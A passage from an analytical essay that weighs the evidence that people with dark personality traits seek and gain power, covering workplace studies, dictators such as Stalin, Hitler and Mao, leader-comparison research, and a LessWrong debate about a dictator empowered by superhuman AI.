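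There is better evidence that people with dark traits want power. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2019 study by Houston in which all four dark tetrad traits, especially narcissism and psychopathy, were associated with a stronger motivation to attain power. It also cites three studies of office politics by O'Reilly and Pfeffer (2021). In one, with 151 US adults, narcissists were more likely to take self-interested political action at work (coefficient 0.17).

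This doesn't fit well with Anderson's results. In the second study, political behaviour, such as building alliances with influential people, correlated more strongly with power than any other behaviour did (0.49), but disagreeable people did no more of it than others. Narcissists may behave this way because they are outgoing and ambitious rather than because they are callous.

The evidence on winning votes is weaker. Nai and Maier (2023) argue that narcissism and extraversion may be especially useful in turbulent times or highly competitive situations. If so, studies of stable companies and quiet elections would underestimate how much these traits help in a crisis.

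### Founders and the heads of AI companies

None of the studies above looked separately at the people who run AI companies. *What is malevolence?* lists the distribution of dark traits among AI developers, and among leaders of influential organisations generally, as a question for future research. The paper relies mostly on population data, partly because discussing particular people's traits has obvious political and social drawbacks.

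Results for employees may not carry over to these companies, because some of their heads founded them. Founders need to attract investors and staff and keep the company in business, rather than win promotions. Brownell (2026) studied 52 new venture teams and found that narcissistic founders' teams survived better, apparently because they suffered less burnout, while psychopathic founders' teams had worse prospects. This is weak evidence about who ends up running a very large company, because the sample was small and the outcome was survival.

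Even a precise figure for technology executives would leave much uncertainty about the small group who control the most advanced AI systems. If that group were ten people drawn at random from the population, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one belonged to the top 1% on a given dark trait. If each person instead had the 3.3% chance of belonging to the top 1% from the worked example, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be about 28%.

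## Assessments of dictators and heads of government from a distance

Hitler, Stalin and Mao never completed a personality questionnaire or a PCL-R interview, so assessments of their characters have to rely on archives, memoirs and biographies. Althaus and Baumann draw on these sources to argue that malevolent people have ruled countries.

### The evidence on Hitler, Stalin and Mao

According to Althaus and Baumann, Stalin repeatedly turned on friends and former comrades, gave detailed instructions for torture and ordered the victims' loved ones to watch. Mao's officials tortured and murdered millions, often on his detailed instructions, and he took pleasure in watching torture. After the attempt on his life in July 1944, Hitler had plotters hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. All three devoted extensive resources to personality cults, which Althaus and Baumann see as a sign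 of colossal narcissism.

Stalin's death sentences are the best-documented part of this record. He personally approved tens of thousands of them, including 3,167 on one day in December 1937, and many of the lists he signed survive. The lists prove that he was willing to kill on a huge scale, but the evidence that he enjoyed it is mostly anecdotal, and several of the anecdotes are open to dispute.

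In one story, Stalin laughed helplessly while someone imitated his old comrade Grigory Zinoviev begging for mercy on the way to execution. The story comes from Alexander Orlov, a Soviet intelligence officer who was in Spain at the time and later defected. The claim that Hitler had the film of the hangings shown "over and over again" comes from his armaments minister, Albert Speer, who spent his later life distancing himself from Hitler. Speer wrote in his memoirs that he had stayed away from the screening, and other people at Hitler's headquarters gave conflicting accounts of whether Hitler watched it.

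Althaus and Baumann cite *Mao: The Unknown Story* by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday as evidence that Mao took pleasure in torture. Andrew Nathan and other China scholars have accused that book of using evidence selectively and relying on sources nobody can check. Althaus and Baumann also cite the historian Frank Dikötter's book on the famine of 1958–1962, which quotes Mao as saying that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Critics who checked the record of the meeting where he said this think he was talking figuratively about cancelling industrial projects. These criticisms weaken the evidence for sadism in particular, though they don't make Mao look kind, since his government went on taking grain from starving villages.

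Personality cults are also ambiguous evidence that a ruler needs admiration. In a conversation with the Hoover Institution, Dikötter discusses how dictators use them, along with fear and lies, to control what people do and think. A ruler who doesn't need admiration could still find a cult useful for that purpose.

### Malignant narcissism and absolute power

In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far*, the political scientist Betty Glad (2002) tried to explain why so many tyrants undermine themselves once in power. She looked at several ancient tyrants and at Stalin, Hitler and Saddam Hussein, and concluded that malignant narcissism, a concept developed by the psychoanalyst Otto Kernberg, fits them best. *Malignant Leadership* (Immelman, 2001) lists the components of malignant narcissism as pathological narcissism, antisocial features, paranoid traits and unconstrained aggression.

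In Glad's account, these traits help a person rise, especially in chaotic times. Someone with grand ambitions and little conscience can break the law and present this as principled resistance, as Stalin did against the Tsar and Hitler against the Weimar Republic. While his power is limited, other people hold his fantasies in check. Once he has consolidated power, nobody dares to contradict him, and he starts to act on his fantasies. His plans then run into difficulties, which he blames on enemies, and he becomes more paranoid and erratic.

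*Part 2; Narcissism and Deliberate Withholding*, a blog post by Talentcel and Narcissism Research, reprints long passages from Glad's paper, including many of its examples. In 1941 Stalin dismissed warnings from his own intelligence services, his commanders and Churchill that Germany would invade. Hitler flew into a rage at high estimates of Soviet tank production. Glad also notes that tyrants tend to resort to cruelty more often over time, which Machiavelli advised against. This suggests that they are not simply calculating how to stay in power.

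Some of Glad's examples are weaker than they look. She writes that Stalin remained in complete seclusion for a week after the German invasion, but the log of visitors to his Kremlin office shows that he held meetings through most of that week. He withdrew to his country house only at the end of it, for about two days. She calls Hitler's decision to halt his tanks before Dunkirk inexplicable, but Gerd von Rundstedt, one of his senior generals, had already paused them and wanted to save them for the rest of the campaign in France. Stalin also died in office at 74 after ruling for more than two decades, so his paranoia may have served him better than Glad's theory implies, though she allows that a tyrant's end depends on his political situation.

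Glad's theory also weakens the case for using these men as evidence that dark traits lead to power. If absolute power made them much worse, their behaviour as dictators is a less reliable guide to what they were like during their rise. Evidence about Stalin in 1910 or Hitler in 1920 would be more useful, but there is much less of it.

### Diagnosing people nobody has examined

In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* polled psychiatrists about Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, and 1,189 of them declared him psychologically unfit for the job. Most had never met him. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule, which bars its members from giving a professional opinion on a public figure they have not examined and who has not consented. The rule does not bind political scientists like Glad. Kernberg himself opposes diagnosing living politicians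 he has not seen, but he calls Hitler and Stalin malignant narcissists. Consent may not be an issue for the dead, but he had not examined either man.

It also doesn't solve the problem of unreliable sources. People who knew a dictator tend to have been his courtiers, victims or relatives, and most of them wrote after he had fallen or died. Some had motives that could bias their accounts, such as Speer's wish to save his own reputation or exiles' wish to warn the world.

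Hindsight may also bias these assessments. Truman said that Stalin "could be depended upon", and Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long. Althaus and Baumann take such mistakes as evidence that malevolent people are hard to recognise, though they admit that some of the praise was probably diplomatic. But if intelligent people who met these men noticed nothing wrong, some of what seems obvious about them now may seem so only because we know what happened later.

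Immelman's article shows how easily an assessor can infer a personality from someone's actions. He wrote it on 17 September 2001, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when he could not yet identify the mastermind. He still thought it plausible that the man was a malignant narcissist, "be it Osama bin Laden or someone else".

Glad's method has a similar flaw. She defines a tyrant as someone who rules without law, puts his own interests before those of his subjects and uses extreme cruelty, so her tyrants are selfish and cruel by definition. To show that such traits are common among rulers, she would have needed to examine rulers selected on some other basis, such as every head of government in Europe in 1935. Writers of "psychohistories" often use grandiosity to explain both a leader's rise and his downfall, as Rosenthal notes in a review of work on narcissism and leadership,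 but that explanation would fit almost any career.

### Studies that compare leaders with one another

Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros (2020) compared experts' ratings of politicians with and without autocratic tendencies. Those with autocratic tendencies scored significantly higher on the dark triad. Althaus and Baumann note that many of them had nonetheless won a majority of votes. This study is better evidence than a biography of one dictator because the experts rated both groups on the same traits.

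But the experts knew which politicians were autocrats. Someone who knows that a president jails journalists will probably rate him as callous, whatever he is like in private. Althaus and Baumann say the ratings may be biased. The autocrats in the sample had also all competed in elections, and they may differ from those who took power in a coup or a civil war.

Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) studied the 42 US presidents up to George W. Bush. More than a hundred biographers and other experts had filled in a general personality questionnaire about the presidents they knew best, and the researchers estimated psychopathic traits from the answers. They compared these estimates with separate surveys in which historians had ranked presidents' performance.

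Bolder presidents got better ratings for overall performance, persuasiveness and handling crises. Theodore Roosevelt scored highest on boldness. Impulsive and antisocial traits had little relationship to historians' ratings, but they were associated with some bad outcomes, such as impeachment resolutions in Congress and tolerating unethical behaviour by subordinates.

This resembles the pattern among ordinary adults, where fearless dominance was linked to holding leadership positions and coldheartedness hardly was. But the study doesn't compare presidents with the candidates they beat, so it can't show that boldness helped them get elected. Historians may also admire boldness, and so describe presidents they already consider great as fearless.

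Personality may also affect how presidents use their power. Althaus and Baumann cite a 2014 study by Gallagher and Allen, which found that presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force.

### Whether the ruler or the system does the harm

Even if Stalin was a psychopath, the Soviet system might have produced much the same terror under someone else. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) tested whether individual leaders matter by studying 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident. Such deaths happen at roughly random times, so if economic growth changes unusually sharply afterwards, the change of leader is the likely reason.

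Growth did change unusually sharply, mainly in autocracies, where a leader faces fewer constraints. Jones and Olken estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leaders' quality changed annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, a very large effect.

This counts against the view that rulers are interchangeable, but it doesn't show that dark traits matter, because Jones and Olken did not measure personality. One autocrat may produce more growth than another because he has better economic ideas, picks better advisers or is healthier. Growth is also a poor proxy for cruelty, since a callous ruler can preside over a boom. A similar study of political killings after leaders' deaths would be more relevant, but it would still need an independent measure of the leaders' personalities.

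Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011) that a ruler's character matters much less than the number of supporters he needs. A democratic leader needs millions of votes, and the cheapest way to please that many people is to provide things everyone can use, such as roads and schools. A dictator has to crush his opponents, but he may need the support of only a few generals and officials. He can pay them privately with money he takes from everybody else, and if he spends it on the public instead, a rival can offer his generals more.

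Bueno de Mesquita has used Leopold II of Belgium to illustrate this. At home, Leopold was a constitutional king during a period of reform. In the Congo, which he controlled personally, his agents killed and mutilated people to make them collect rubber. The same man ruled both places, so his personality can't explain the difference between them. It may still help explain the violence in the Congo, because other rulers with the same freedom might have been less brutal.

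A critic on the forum where Althaus and Baumann posted their essay made a related argument, using data on 109 dictatorships from 1985 to 1996 that the political scientist James Vreeland published in 2008. On a five-point scale, torture averaged 3.1 in dictatorships that allowed several parties and 2.8 in those that didn't. The critic argued that if sadistic or narcissistic rulers were the main cause, torture should be worst in the states that ban all dissent. He suggested that governments use torture to enforce the boundary between permitted and forbidden dissent, and that a regime with no opposition parties has less of a boundary to enforce.

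The difference is real but small, roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so personality could still matter a lot. The critic conceded this in the discussion that followed. The data leave out the years when Hitler, Stalin and Mao ruled. The argument also depends on rulers who ban other parties being more sadistic than those who allow them, which nobody has measured.

Althaus and Baumann answer that political instability and the lack of rule of law favor harsh people, because anyone reluctant to murder or betray is at a considerable disadvantage. If so, the two explanations overlap, because *The Dictator's Handbook* describes what a ruler must do to survive, and people with dark traits are more willing to do it. Someone with more scruples might never seek the position, or might step down if keeping it meant killing people. Such people don't become famous dictators, so a survey of dictators will miss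 them.

This answer also limits what anyone can infer from a dictator's crimes. In a country with repeated coups, purging the officer corps may be a ruler's only way to stay alive, and a fairly ordinary person might do it if he had seen his predecessors killed. Purges of rivals are therefore weaker evidence of malevolence than violence against people who posed no threat.

Althaus and Baumann also point to rulers who did relatively well in autocratic systems, including Juan Carlos I of Spain, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Marcus Aurelius. Marcus Aurelius is a useful case because his son Commodus, one of Glad's tyrants, inherited the same empire with almost the same institutions and let his soldiers plunder the population. However, hostile senators wrote much of what survives about Commodus.

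Khrushchev, another of their examples, is less convincing. He did far less harm as leader than Stalin had, but he had helped carry out Stalin's purges in Moscow and Ukraine. His case is good evidence that it mattered who led the Soviet Union, but it hardly shows that he had a gentle character.

### Ideology as a rival or joint cause

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts more weight on beliefs. Althaus and his co-authors define fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. They looked at 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 68% of the 266 million deaths, and the essay names fanaticism as a major driver of eight of them, all but the First World War and Leopold's rule in the Congo.

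The authors classified the episodes themselves and say that many of their decisions were debatable. They also treat personality as an additional cause rather than a competing one. They think leaders of fanatical movements were often malignant narcissists, while the followers were frequently ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. *Rethinking Totalitarian Ideology* makes a stronger case for the role of beliefs. It argues that what Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had in common was a set of attitudes and outlooks, and that scholars should stop defining totalitarianism by its institutions.

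Ideology may explain why so many people obeyed these rulers, while personality helps to explain who ended up giving the orders. But the two are hard to separate in a particular ruler. Antisemitism was central to both Nazi ideology and Hitler's character, and a biographer who counts the Holocaust as evidence of Hitler's sadism ignores the possibility that Hitler thought it was right.

### What a dictator would want if he were secure

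Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, thinks people greatly exaggerate how evil powerful people are. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), he accepts that leaders of autocracies are somewhat more likely to be evil, but argues that most of the selection must be for competence. In the comments, he guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil.

To pick one person out of 134 million, you have to halve the group 27 times. Restricting the choice to the most evil tenth of the population takes only a little over three of those halvings, which leaves almost 24 for intelligence, ambition, connections and luck.

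Habryka may well be right about this, but it doesn't contradict Althaus and Baumann, because selection can be overwhelmingly for competence and still favour dark traits considerably. In the earlier worked example, where only one person in a million rose to the top, a trait that explained less than 3% of the variation in success still made people in its top 1% six times as common among leaders.

One commenter also doubts that competence and ruthlessness can be separated in a dictatorship, because reaching the top largely takes skill at stopping rivals from organising, and Stalin did that through his paranoia.

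The title of Habryka's essay refers to "coherent extrapolated volition". A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts, could think much more clearly and had plenty of time to reflect. ("Coherent" strictly applies to combining many people's wishes.) Habryka imagines a Putin who has a superhuman AI to help him do all this and no rivals left to fear. Drawing on *The Dictator's Handbook*, he argues that rulers do many of their worst deeds to keep power. He thinks Putin probably doesn't enjoy faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. He adds that Putin has friends and people he loves, and on reflection would probably want a world full of flourishing people.

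Habryka considers whether such a ruler would torture his enemies forever. He thinks that would be terrible but limited, because even a vengeful dictator has only so many enemies. To outweigh the good in the rest of the universe, he argues, the dictator would have to create vast numbers of new victims, and he gives Putin only about a 3% chance of being someone who takes pleasure in torture. Habryka would rather have Putin's considered wishes decide the future than have an empty universe or one shaped by an AI with inhuman values.

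Many commenters disagreed. Thane Ruthenis replied that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, which is different from enjoying adoration. A ruler who enjoyed this would want victims even if he had nothing to fear. Ruthenis added that a selfish dictator might not create a flourishing civilisation, and might keep only a small circle of people who lived and died at his whim.

Another commenter observed that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal once nobody could check them. This is close to Glad's theory, and it is the most relevant historical evidence against Habryka, who expects security to make rulers kinder. But it isn't decisive, because Stalin's own lieutenants could always have killed him, so he was never as secure as the ruler Habryka imagines.

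A separate reply to Habryka uses Hitler to discuss whether cruelty would survive reflection. If he first learned everything about economics, sociology and psychology, he might realise that Jews had not caused the problems he blamed on them, and give up his antisemitism. If he first became able to alter his own mind, he might make his beliefs permanent so that nothing he learned could change them. The reply includes a guess, not based on data, that between 5% and 50% of people value the suffering of others for its own sake. Another commenter, also without data, put the share of people with more sadism than empathy at about 1%, and the chance that an all-powerful ruler would be one of them at about 10%.

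*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people. In the US, the UK and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents consistently favoured extreme punishment that lasts forever, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These respondents agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain without end.

Habryka expects that many such views would disappear if people knew more. In the comments, he criticises the essay for classing hundreds of millions of people as fanatics, and points out that most people who get caught up in extreme movements mellow when their surroundings change. This is a reasonable objection to treating survey answers as fixed values, but it is less reassuring about a ruler who controls his own surroundings.

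Several commenters thought that a real Putin with total power would never reflect in this way, because most people have little interest in questioning their own values. Habryka expects that over centuries Putin would at least choose to become more intelligent, though one commenter replied that Putin could do so without ever reconsidering what he wants. Habryka also agrees that most of the ways Putin could gain such power would turn out much worse than the one Habryka describes, and says his argument doesn't apply to them.
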